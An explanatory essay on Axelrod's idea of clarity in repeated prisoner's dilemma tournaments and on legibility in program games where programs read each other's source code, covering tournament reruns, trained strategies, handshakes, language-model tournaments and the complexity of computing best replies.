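# Clear strategies in repeated games and easily verified code in games between transparent programs

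## What did Axelrod mean by clarity, and what changes when programs can read each other?

Game theory studies situations in which the best choice for one participant depends on what the others choose. In many of these situations, two sides would both gain by cooperating, but each would gain even more by cheating a cooperative partner, so it matters a great deal what each can find out about the other. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that a player who meets the same opponent repeatedly benefits from being easy to understand, which he called clarity, because an opponent who recognizes the player's pattern can adapt to it. A separate body of work, also dating back to the 1980s, studies players that are computer programs and receive each other's source code before acting. Because each program has the opponent's whole rule from the start, the relevant property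 becomes legibility, a relative of clarity. Legibility is how readily a given reader, with given means, can correctly establish what an agent will do from its code or description.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments

Both bodies of work take most of their examples from the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented at the RAND Corporation around 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod (1984) used the following payoffs in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

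| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it scores higher either way. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers. For repeated play, Axelrod also requires that steady cooperation score higher than taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 points a round with these payoffs.

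Repetition can change the answer, but not if both players know which round is the last. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the end is uncertain, defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the opponent did in the round before. Suppose that each round counts for 90 percent as much as the previous one, either because the game may stop or because the players prefer to get points sooner. An opponent who always cooperates with tit-for-tat then collects 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, for a total of 30 points. Always defecting brings 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, or 14 in all after discounting. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, brings 26.3. Axelrod proved that with these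 payoffs nothing does better against tit-for-tat than always cooperating, so long as the next round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the present one.

This shows how to play against tit-for-tat, but not whether to use it, since no strategy in the repeated game is best against every opponent. To study that question, Axelrod held a computer tournament. He received fourteen programs from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, added one that chose at random, and played every program against every other and against a copy of itself in games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points a game, where two steady cooperators would get 600 each. Axelrod circulated his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament, this time with a small chance of the game ending after each round,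 so that nobody could plan for the last one. Sixty-two programs arrived from six countries. All the entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and were free to submit it, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Nice means that it never defects first, retaliatory means that it answers a defection with an immediate defection, and forgiving means that after that one reply it cooperates again as soon as the opponent does. The evidence for niceness is the most direct. In the first tournament the eight nice programs took the top eight places, and in the second the correlation between niceness and score was 0.58. Axelrod offered no comparable measurement of clarity, which he used to explain why tit-for-tat won.

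It would be easy to take clarity for brevity, since tit-for-tat was the shortest program that anyone entered in either tournament. The results do not bear this out. On average short programs did neither better nor worse than long ones. In the second tournament tit-for-tat took up five program statements, but the third-placed entry ran to 77 and the eighth-placed to 112, while two entries of six statements finished 54th and 57th. The random program, at four statements shorter even than tit-for-tat, came next to last. (Nor do all later winners resemble tit-for-tat: in a study of 195 strategies, which the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology summarizes in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, the successful ones were also clever and adaptable.)

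### Why Axelrod thought that clarity pays

In Axelrod's short version of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, clarity matters "so that the other player can recognize and adapt to your pattern of action." The book gives three conditions for this. Players must have tit-for-tat in mind as a possibility, recognize it easily when they meet it, and then see easily that trying to exploit it does not pay. The last condition ties clarity to retaliation, because a program that always cooperates is at least as easy to recognize as tit-for-tat, but a player who recognizes it can defect and take 5 points a round.

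Axelrod argued against obscure strategies by comparing them to random ones. Against a player who decides by coin toss, defecting earns 3 points a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5. Neither choice affects later tosses, so the best reply is always to defect. A complicated rule may respond to its opponent, but if the opponent cannot detect the response, it will treat the rule as random. As Axelrod put it, "too much complexity can appear to be total chaos." Some programs in the second tournament tested for unresponsive opponents, and they often gave up on opponents that would eventually have cooperated with a more patient rule.

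Leslie Downing's entry in the first tournament shows the mechanism, because it built an explicit model of its opponent. It kept running estimates of how often the opponent cooperated after Downing's program had cooperated and how often after it had defected. If the two were about equal, the program treated the opponent as unresponsive and defected. If the opponent clearly rewarded cooperation, the program cooperated. It initially assumed that the opponent was unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat's replies soon made the two estimates differ, and tit-for-tat scored 597 points against Downing's program. The runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, scored 601, and the other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. Since the nice programs all scored about 600 with one another, the games against Downing's program did much to decide the order at the top.

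The case is only partly evidence for clarity. James Friedman's program never cooperates again after a single defection, and this lack of forgiveness would have locked it into mutual defection with Downing's program, however well Downing's program modeled it. Downing's program could use a visible link between its own moves and the replies, but a program did not have to be short to provide one. The Tideman and Chieruzzi program ran to 41 lines, while an entry by Bernard Grofman that scored only 309 had 8.

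This depends on the players having some interests in common. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so it helps to hide one's intentions and confuse the opponent. Complexity helps too. Axelrod mentions that the least complex program in the second world computer chess championship finished last. Its author, Johann Joss, also entered the first prisoner's dilemma tournament, with a version of tit-for-tat that occasionally defected without provocation, and came twelfth out of fifteen. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player needs the opponent's cooperation to score well, and an opponent who misjudges the player is likely to withhold it.

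Clarity in this sense depends on what an opponent can learn from play, and even a very simple rule can become clear too late. Friedman's permanent retaliation is easy to describe, and in theory it gives an opponent the strongest possible reason never to defect. Yet it came 52nd in the second tournament, the worst of the 39 nice entries. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) traced the failure to the program having no way to communicate its threat in advance. It behaves exactly as tit-for-tat does until the first defection, so an opponent learns of the threat too late to avoid the retaliation, whereas one that had read the code would have known from the start.

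The game theorist Ken Binmore thought Axelrod had asked for more than cooperation needs. In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore wrote that for cooperation to evolve, a new strategy only needs to be able to recognize a copy of itself. That is much easier than understanding a stranger, and it is one of the easiest tasks for programs that can read each other.

### Games between programs that read each other

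Axelrod's contestants were programs, but none had access to another's code. He assumed that players cannot commit themselves to a strategy and that they learn about each other only from the moves already made. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* describes a 2025 reconstruction that runs the original Fortran code. In each round, the tournament software passes the history of the match to a program and gets back a decision.

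In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and returns an action. The two actions then determine the payoffs as usual. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists McAfee (1984, the year of Axelrod's book), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) as inventors of the idea. Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium, the solution concept that most later work uses.

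Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(p‖q) for the action that program p returns when it reads program q. If the players submit p and q, the outcome is the pair of actions run(p‖q) and run(q‖p), and each player receives the prisoner's dilemma payoff for that pair. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by switching programs while the other player's program stayed the same. This definition requires every program to return an action, so Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that halt when run on one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a convention under which a program that never halts is assigned a default action, such as defection.

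For a small example, let the players choose among three programs. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates. DefectBot ignores its input and defects. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The payoffs for a single round are then:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
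| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection was the equilibrium of the original game. Two CliqueBots form another, in which each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. This sustains cooperation without a second round in which to punish defection, because CliqueBot responds to the other program's text before either player receives a payoff.

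A program that can read its opponent's code thus doesn't have to infer the opponent's rule slowly from past moves, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on the theory of these games, points out in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that a legal program could cooperate or defect depending on whether the fifth character of the other's code is an "a". Real entrants have used tests not much better than that. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which a number of programs checked the opponent's code for a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

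### Four meanings of "simple code"

The obvious advice to anyone who wants other programs to read an agent correctly is to keep its code simple. But "simple" can mean that the code is short, that it is identical to a standard the reader already knows, that a reader can easily analyze it, or that it comes with a certificate, meaning a proof or other evidence that the reader can check at less cost than finding it. These come apart quite badly. Consider the following program:

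```
n = 1
repeat:
    if x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 for some integers x, y, z from -n to n:
        return C
    n = n + 1
```

The program's description length, the length of its text, is tiny. It ignores its opponent and can only return cooperation, but if no such integers exist, it runs forever, which counts as defection under the default convention. Nobody knew whether they exist until 2019, so a reader in 2018 could have understood every line and still had no idea whether the program cooperates. If the program capped n at some enormous number and defected on reaching it, it would always halt and so satisfy the stricter rule of Duclaux and colleagues, but this would not have helped that reader much.

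A program of ten thousand lines may do a lot of arithmetic but contain no loops, calls to other code or early exits, and end in "return C". A reader can establish very quickly that it always cooperates, because almost none of the text affects the action. Description length is therefore a poor guide to verification cost, which matters to the reader and is the time, proof length or money it takes to establish a stated property of a program.

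A reader can check that a program is identical to a known standard without analyzing it. Duclaux and colleagues count the weights of a trained model among the things that can serve as a program. Such a file may hold billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, but a reader with a public copy can check that the two match number by number. The reader then knows as much about the agent's behavior as people already knew about the standard's. The comparison also rejects programs that are easy to analyze. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld imagines one player writing "cooperate if the programs are equal, otherwise defect" and the other writing "defect if they are different, otherwise cooperate". These one-line rules are meant to do the same thing, but the programs defect against each other because their text differs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016)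 notes that the same happens if one agent is written in C++ and the other in Python.

A certificate gives the reader something to check without changing the code. In 2019 the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three seventeen-digit integers, one of them negative, whose cubes add up to 42. Finding them took a very large search across many computers. Anyone given the program above and those three numbers can confirm with a little multiplication that the program, left to run, returns C. The code is the same as it was in 2018, but it is more legible now because the reader can use the three numbers to check it.

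For most statements about a program's behavior, the certificate would be a formal proof, which a machine can check step by step however it was found. Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results about program games in Lean 4, a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, which checks proofs, confirms them. Some programs search for the proof themselves. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds, within a fixed limit on length, a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If the opponent supplied the proof along with its code, such a program would only have to check it.

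## Do clear strategies still win repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments?

Tit-for-tat still wins most reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, but larger and more varied tournaments have other winners, mostly strategies that a computer search tuned for high scores. This is good evidence against simplicity as general advice but much weaker evidence against clarity, because clarity can help a player only if its opponents try to infer its strategy, and few of the programs in these tournaments do.

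### Rerunning Axelrod's second tournament

Axelrod ran his second tournament only once, and some entries used random numbers, so luck played a part in the order at the top. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* repeated it 25,000 times with the original code. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program, which originally came third, won 31 percent, and seven other programs shared the rest. The top two averaged 2.878 and 2.861 points a round, so Borufsen's program could easily have won the original tournament. Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, fell to 12th. Its surviving version had a bug that could carry a count over from one match to the next. The researchers corrected the bug, but nobody knows whether it affected Axelrod's own results.

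Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, with extra rules for getting out of mutual defection and cycles of alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the opponent looks random or mostly uncooperative. Axelrod's case for clarity depends on opponents like this one, which stop cooperating with a player whose moves look random.

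The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won before, so many of them wrote programs that resembled it or were meant to cooperate with it, and players cooperated in 75 percent of moves on average. If clarity helped tit-for-tat here, it may have helped mainly because the people writing the other programs knew exactly what tit-for-tat would do and could plan for it before play began.

The reconstruction also tested how a few more entries would have changed the results. It added every possible combination of one to four strategies, drawn from 209 in Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to the original field. It calculated the outcomes of the resulting tournaments, nearly 79 million in all, from stored match results. Tit-for-tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent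 with four.

Tit-for-tat is hard to beat in this field, but that may be because of the particular programs entered. Vincent Knight, the lead author, argues in a blog post, also called *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, that the original entries suited tit-for-tat unusually well, and concludes: "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." The regression that Axelrod used to analyze his results also supports this view. In the reruns, a program's scores against five of the 63 entries account for about 96 percent of the variation in overall scores, so a different handful of opponents might have produced a different ranking.

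Part of this criticism does not apply to Axelrod, who accepted from the start that no strategy is best against every opponent. But he also drew general advice from the two tournaments, such as not to be too clever, and how reliable that advice is depends on how representative the opponents in them were.

His tournaments also left out noise, a small chance that a player's move comes out as the opposite of what its strategy chose. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. When the reconstruction flipped 1 percent of moves, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. This is a little unfair to the original entrants, as the paper acknowledges, since many of them would have planned for errors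 if the rules had mentioned any.

### Larger fields and trained strategies

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran the largest study of varied tournaments, which the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology summarized. They repeatedly drew a random number of strategies from the library, from 3 up to all 195. Each group played four kinds of tournament, with a fixed or an uncertain number of rounds and with or without noise. The total was 45,600 tournaments according to the paper and 45,686 according to Knight's post *Properties of winning strategies* (2025). The main results use only the tournaments in which the chance of a flipped move, or of the match ending after a given round, was at most 10 percent. That leaves more than a thousand tournaments with noise, a similar number with an uncertain end, and 117 with both.

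Because the tournaments differed in size, the paper converts each placing to a scale from 0 for the winner to 1 for last place, and ranks strategies by their median on that scale. A median of 0 means that a strategy won at least half the tournaments it entered.

| Tournament | Best three strategies, with median rank |
|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007), Evolved FSM 16 (0.010), EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (0.011) |
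| Fixed length, noise | DBS (0.000), Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008), Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (0.013) |
| Uncertain length, no noise | Evolved FSM 16 (0.000), Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.013), MEM2 (0.027) |
| Uncertain length, noise | Raider (0.022), MEM2 (0.037), Prober 3 (0.039) |

Tit-for-tat is not among the top fifteen strategies in any of the four tournament types. Its placings roughly follow a bell curve, while those of the leading strategies cluster near zero, the best placing. It did best in tournaments with an uncertain length and no noise.

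Some rules that are about as easy to state as tit-for-tat, but far less forgiving, did make the lists. Friedman's rule, which retaliates permanently after a single defection, came tenth when the length was uncertain and eighth when there was also noise. It had come 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament. Fool Me Once, which retaliates permanently after the second defection, came twelfth in both kinds of fixed-length tournament.

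The strategies with "Evolved" in their names come from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). The researchers chose a general form for a strategy, with many adjustable settings, and let a search program choose the settings. The program played many versions against strategies from a collection of more than 170, kept the versions with the highest average scores, and made new ones by combining the survivors and changing them at random. A related search method produced a group of strategies called Gamblers. Training usually took fewer than 100 generations and a few hours on ordinary hardware, according to *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017).

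The simplest form is a lookup table. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 uses the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two. Each of these six moves is either cooperation or defection, so the table lists a response for each of 64 possible cases. A Gambler has a similar table, but each entry gives a probability of cooperating. A finite-state machine (FSM in the names) is always in one of a fixed number of states, 16 in the best versions. Its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. Hidden Markov models (HMM) are similar, but their next move and next state depend partly on chance. The neural networks (ANN) turn 17 facts about the match, such as the round number and the opponent's total defections, into a decision, and a single layer of five units is enough to do well.

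Harper and colleagues tested trained strategies against the library. They ran the tournament 50,000 times, with 176 strategies and 200 rounds per match. Without noise, trained strategies took the first eleven places. The best averaged 2.955 points a round, against 2.841 for the strategy in 15th place. Tit-for-tat won none of the repetitions. With 5 percent noise, the winner was DBS, a strategy that people had designed for noisy games and that analyzes its opponent as it plays. Trained strategies took the next five places, and two of them had trained with noise.

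The trained strategies had an advantage that tit-for-tat did not, because they had been trained against much the same opponents they met in the tournament. Glynatsi and her co-authors say they therefore expected these strategies to do well in standard tournaments, though they still found the result notable when the entrants were chosen at random. The 2025 reconstruction was a slightly harder test. It combined the whole library with Axelrod's original entries, for a field of 272, and eleven of the top fifteen were trained strategies. Third place went to a hand-designed variant of tit-for-tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place.

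### Where the extra points come from

Without noise, nice strategies, which never defect first, cooperate with each other in every round, however complicated they are. The best trained strategies in Harper and colleagues' tournament were nice, as tit-for-tat is, so they and tit-for-tat score the same against every nice strategy. The whole difference in their total scores must come from matches against opponents that defect first.

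In those matches tit-for-tat only copies its opponent's previous move, so it can never finish ahead of its opponent. The trained strategies can finish ahead, because although they cooperate with strong opponents, they retaliate against weaker ones that try a defection and often go on to exploit them. But beating the most opponents did not produce the highest total score. Unconditional defection and a close relative each beat about 161 of their 175 opponents, more than any other program, yet neither was among the top fifteen by total score.

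It doesn't take a complicated rule to collect these extra points. One of the Gamblers, PSO Gambler Mem1, looks only at the previous round and consists of four probabilities:

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that it cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| It cooperated, the opponent defected | 52% |
| It defected, the opponent cooperated | 0% |
| Both defected | 12% |

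The third row shows how the strategy exploits weak opponents. If it defects and the opponent still cooperates, it defects again. It came tenth out of 176, ahead of every strategy outside the trained group. It is simple enough that a reader with the code would understand it within a minute. But an opponent that saw only its moves would need many rounds to estimate the probabilities, and might never see some of the four cases.

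EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 shows the same gap between code and play on a larger scale. Anyone who has its table can look up its response to any history, but an opponent that defects in the first two rounds will never see how it responds to opponents that began by cooperating. A strategy can therefore have legible code but very little clarity in Axelrod's sense.

### What "be clever" rests on

As Glynatsi and her co-authors summarize it, Axelrod's advice was to avoid envy, meaning not to try to score more than the opponent, to be nice, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever by scheming to exploit the opponent. The Max Planck Institute renders the last item as "keep it simple." The 2024 paper revises the list as follows:

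- Be nice if there is no noise or if matches are long.
- Retaliate readily in short matches, and be generous when there is noise.
- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the environment, including the other strategies in it.

The evidence for the last item is fairly direct. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated at close to the average rate for the field. This may also explain the early success of tit-for-tat, which copies its opponents and so cooperates at near the average rate wherever it plays.

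The paper has no such measurement for "be clever", because cleverness is not among the more than twenty features it records for strategies and tournaments. It infers the value of cleverness from the top-ranked strategies, many of which are trained or have elaborate rules. The closest feature it records is memory usage, the share of a match that a strategy takes into account when it chooses a move. Longer memory is correlated with better rank, but the correlation is only about 0.1 in fixed-length tournaments without noise and 0.08 with noise. After controlling for other features, going from almost no memory to complete memory improved a strategy's rank by 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is one place in a tournament of 101 players.

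Memory is not a good measure of a strategy's cleverness. Fool Me Once needs complete memory because it counts defections over the whole match, but its rule takes one sentence. The lookup table with 64 entries needs a memory of only six moves. The 2024 study shows that strategies with elaborate rules can win and that earlier advice against them was too broad. Its data cannot show how much of their success comes from the elaborate rules and how much from training on the right opponents.

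### Why these tournaments reveal little about clarity

Axelrod's argument for clarity applies only when an opponent changes its behavior once it recognizes the strategy it is facing. Most strategies in the library apply a fixed rule to the history of moves. Permanent retaliation, for instance, responds to a defection the same way whether it came from tit-for-tat, a neural network or a strategy that moves at random. Being easy to understand gives a player no advantage against such an opponent. Harper and colleagues also barred players from inspecting their opponents, identifying them by name or remembering anything from earlier matches, so players could recognize an opponent's strategy only from its moves in the current match.

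In the 2024 study, whether a strategy made some of its choices at random had practically no correlation with its rank, no more than about 0.01 in any of the four types of tournament. This result fits this explanation well, since randomized strategies should have done worse if opponents rewarded predictable behavior. The test is rough, though, because some strategies in the random group, such as a tit-for-tat that occasionally forgives a defection, are still quite predictable.

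The exceptions are programs like DBS and Borufsen's, which do model their opponent. They did well, especially with noise, so modeling opponents seems to help. Their results don't show whether being easy to model also helps. To test that, one would have to take two strategies that do equally well against fixed rules, make one harder to recognize, and compare their scores against opponents that build models. Average scores against a large field can't test this, because the few opponents that could reward clarity account for only a small part of the total.

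Because of its training, the finished strategy may also not need to recognize tit-for-tat during a match. The search program tried many responses to each opponent in the collection and kept those that scored well. If tit-for-tat was one of those opponents, versions that defected against it lost points and tended to disappear, leaving a strategy whose settings already suit it. Tit-for-tat would then get cooperation partly because its responses were consistent enough for the search to learn from. A strategy that tolerated defection was just as easy to learn from, but the search favored versions that exploited it.

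### Recognition through opening moves

Some strategies benefit from being recognized only by their own kind. Knight and colleagues studied this with 164 strategies, matched two at a time in evolving populations of 2 to 14 players. At each step, one player reproduces, with probability proportional to its payoffs, and its copy replaces a random player. This repeats until everyone uses the same strategy. If two strategies are equally good, a single newcomer in a population of ten has a one-in-ten chance of taking over. A strategy is a good invader if it beats that chance as a newcomer, and good at resisting invasion if it keeps newcomers below it.

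Strategies with long memories and complicated rules generally did well in the larger populations. The best invaders were trained for high total payoffs. The strategies best at resisting invasion used a handshake, a fixed series of opening moves that lets copies of a strategy recognize one another.

Two of the handshakes arose in training without anyone planning them. The researchers trained three finite-state machines to take over populations in which they started with half the places. The first, TF1, opens with two cooperations and a defection. If the opponent does the same, TF1 then cooperates for as long as the opponent does. The second, TF2, cooperates once and defects twice against its own copy before settling into cooperation. The third was trained with 1 percent noise and did not develop a handshake. This is only one case, but noise could plausibly make handshakes less useful, because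 a single flipped move can make a copy look like a different strategy.

With the usual payoffs, each TF1 player loses 2 points in the handshake, since both defect once and get 1 instead of 3. TF2 players lose 4. Both strategies lose more when they meet other strategies. Only one other strategy in the study established cooperation with TF1, and that took about 20 rounds. This is a serious handicap in an ordinary tournament. In Harper and colleagues' field of 176, TF1 and TF2 outscored most of their opponents in individual matches, but neither made the top fifteen by total score.

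A handshake lets a strategy recognize copies of itself in repeated play, roughly as CliqueBot does by comparing source code, but any program can copy three opening moves. TF1 limits the damage by retaliating if an opponent defects after passing the test. An older strategy, Handshake, lacks this protection, so an impostor could play the opening correctly and then defect in every remaining round, earning 5 points each time.

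These results support Binmore's objection that Axelrod asked for more than cooperation needs. The handshake strategies are very unclear to strangers, yet they maintain cooperation among themselves and keep others out. But they are better at defending a population than at entering one, because a lone newcomer has no copies to recognize and has to cooperate with the existing strategy. The best invaders were mostly strategies that start by cooperating and retaliate when necessary.

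### Tournaments with language models

Language models might be a better test of clarity, because a model can form a view of its opponent and explain it in words. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with models from OpenAI and Google, and added one from Anthropic in the last. Before each move, they gave the model the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after that round, and the moves so far. The model had to give its reasons before choosing.

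In six of the tournaments, the models competed with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. Each of the twelve types started with two copies. After every phase, copies of types with above-average scores could replace copies of the others, and the fifth phase determined the final number of copies of each type.

| Models and chance of ending after each round | Tit-for-tat copies at the end | Most numerous at the end |
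|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older models, 25% | 3 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer models, 10% | 2 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer models, 25% | 2 | All equal (2 each) |
| Newer models, 75% | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer models, 10%, with random players added back | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |

(Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points, and otherwise switches.)

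Tit-for-tat usually survived, and once it was the only type to grow, but it did not take over. Moderate differences in score don't show up in the table, because under the tournament's formula a type with two copies has to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third and about 13 percent below to lose one. Each condition also ran only once. Tit-for-tat's disappearance in the fifth row is unsurprising because three-quarters of those matches ended after the first round, before a player could reward or punish anything. Google's Gemini almost always defected there, while OpenAI's model cooperated 96 percent of the time and died out.

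The Bayesian player is the most relevant to clarity because it tries to identify its opponent's strategy. It assumes that its opponent is playing tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation, unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection, updates the probability of each after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely one. With the newer models and long matches, it grew from two copies to seven. In the seventh tournament, against three language models and a random player, it tied with Gemini for first place. Tit-for-tat is one of the four strategies it can identify, yet tit-for-tat gained no copies in any tournament where the Bayesian player did well.

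These models were small even for 2025, and newer ones may play quite differently. The wording of the prompt also strongly influences how a model plays, according to *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which ran a similar tournament with Axelrod's payoffs and 20 repetitions of each pairing. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models describe a complete strategy in advance. That strategy was turned into a Python program, so the model made no decisions during a match.

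Payne and Alloui-Cros report that their models, Gemini in particular, often identified the kind of strategy they were facing and adjusted to it. But one explanation they quote suggests that Gemini, despite having the full history of the match, mistook one of the clearest strategies in the literature for a hostile one. The opponent was generous tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move but forgives a defection 10 percent of the time. After three rounds, Gemini defected, giving as its reason that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once and was likely to defect again. But generous tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and defects only in response to a defection, so both of those defections must have been responses to Gemini's own.

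## When does it pay to be easy to recognize?

An opponent that mistakes a reciprocating strategy for a hostile one, as Gemini did, has little reason to cooperate with it. But being recognized correctly only helps a player if cooperating is then the opponent's best reply. Axelrod proved that cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat if the next round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the present one. The best reply to more complicated strategies is harder to calculate, and for some of them no computer program can find it.

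### Strategies as small machines

Game theorists often describe a strategy for a repeated game as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a kind called a Moore machine, which has a list of states, a starting state, a move for each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's latest move.

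Tit-for-tat needs two states, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects. It starts in the cooperating state, and after each round it goes to the state that matches the opponent's last move. Always cooperating and always defecting need only one state each, because nothing the opponent does changes the next move. Friedman's permanent retaliation, usually called Grim, also has two states and differs from tit-for-tat in one transition. Once it is in the defecting state, it stays there even if the opponent cooperates. A strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then cooperates again needs four states, three of them to count the rounds of punishment.

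The number of states is a rough measure of how much a strategy has to keep track of. It ignores how complicated the rule for changing states is, and Rubinstein himself called it very naive.

### The best reply to tit-for-tat

An opponent that knows it is playing tit-for-tat only has to consider which of two states tit-for-tat is in, about to cooperate or about to defect, because nothing else about the past affects its later moves. If the chance of another round is always the same, the future also looks the same each time a state comes up, so the opponent loses nothing by always making the same choice in that state. Even a sophisticated opponent therefore has only three patterns of play to compare.

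Write w for the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected totals are:

- Always cooperating: 3 + 3w + 3w² + ... = 3/(1 − w)
- Always defecting: 5 + w + w² + ... = 5 + w/(1 − w)
- Alternating, starting with defection: 5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + ... = 5/(1 − w²)

Multiplying both payoffs by 1 − w shows that always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or w ≥ 1/2. Multiplying by 1 − w² instead shows that it does at least as well as alternating if 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. The second condition is stricter, so the threshold is 2/3.

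| Continuation probability | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Always defecting is the best reply if w is below 1/4, and alternating is best between 1/4 and 2/3.

The same arithmetic shows how much an opponent loses by testing tit-for-tat. If w is 0.9 and the opponent defects once and then always cooperates, it gets 5 points in the first round, 0 in the second, when tit-for-tat retaliates, and 24.3 from the remaining rounds. The total is 29.3, only 0.7 less than if it had cooperated from the start. Against Grim, an opponent that defects once can do no better than defect forever, which leaves it with 14 points instead of 30. So tit-for-tat is simple, an opponent can test it with little loss, and the opponent still has good reason to return to cooperating afterward.

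### How the opponent's task grows

An opponent that sees only moves has to work out which machine it is playing against, and the number of possible machines grows very fast with the number of states. If the first state on the list is always the starting state, there are 2 machines with one state, 64 with two, 5,832 with three, more than a million with four and 312.5 million with five. The opponent doesn't have to tell them all apart, because many play identically, but it may never see some of the states of the machine it is facing.

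A designer can deliberately make a machine much harder to recognize from its play. For example, a machine with eleven states can defect until the opponent has made a particular series of ten moves, and always cooperate after that. A wrong move sends it back to the start. There are 1,024 possible series, and the machine's moves give no hint of which one is right, but someone who has its list of states and transitions can read the series off.

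An opponent who knows a player's machine still has to compute a reply. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, studied a player who knows the game and all the opponents' automata. If the number of players is fixed, the player can find a best-reply automaton in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the number of players can grow, the problem becomes difficult, because the best move can depend on the states of all the opponents together. Ten opponents with two states each have 1,024 possible combinations of states.

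Uncertainty about the opponent's automaton can make finding a best reply hard even with two players. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) considers a player who knows only how likely each of several automata is. In general, finding a best reply to this mixture takes more than polynomial time, as does checking whether a given automaton is a best reply. Both problems become polynomial again if the player knows in advance how many automata are possible, for instance because the opponent can only use automata of a certain size.

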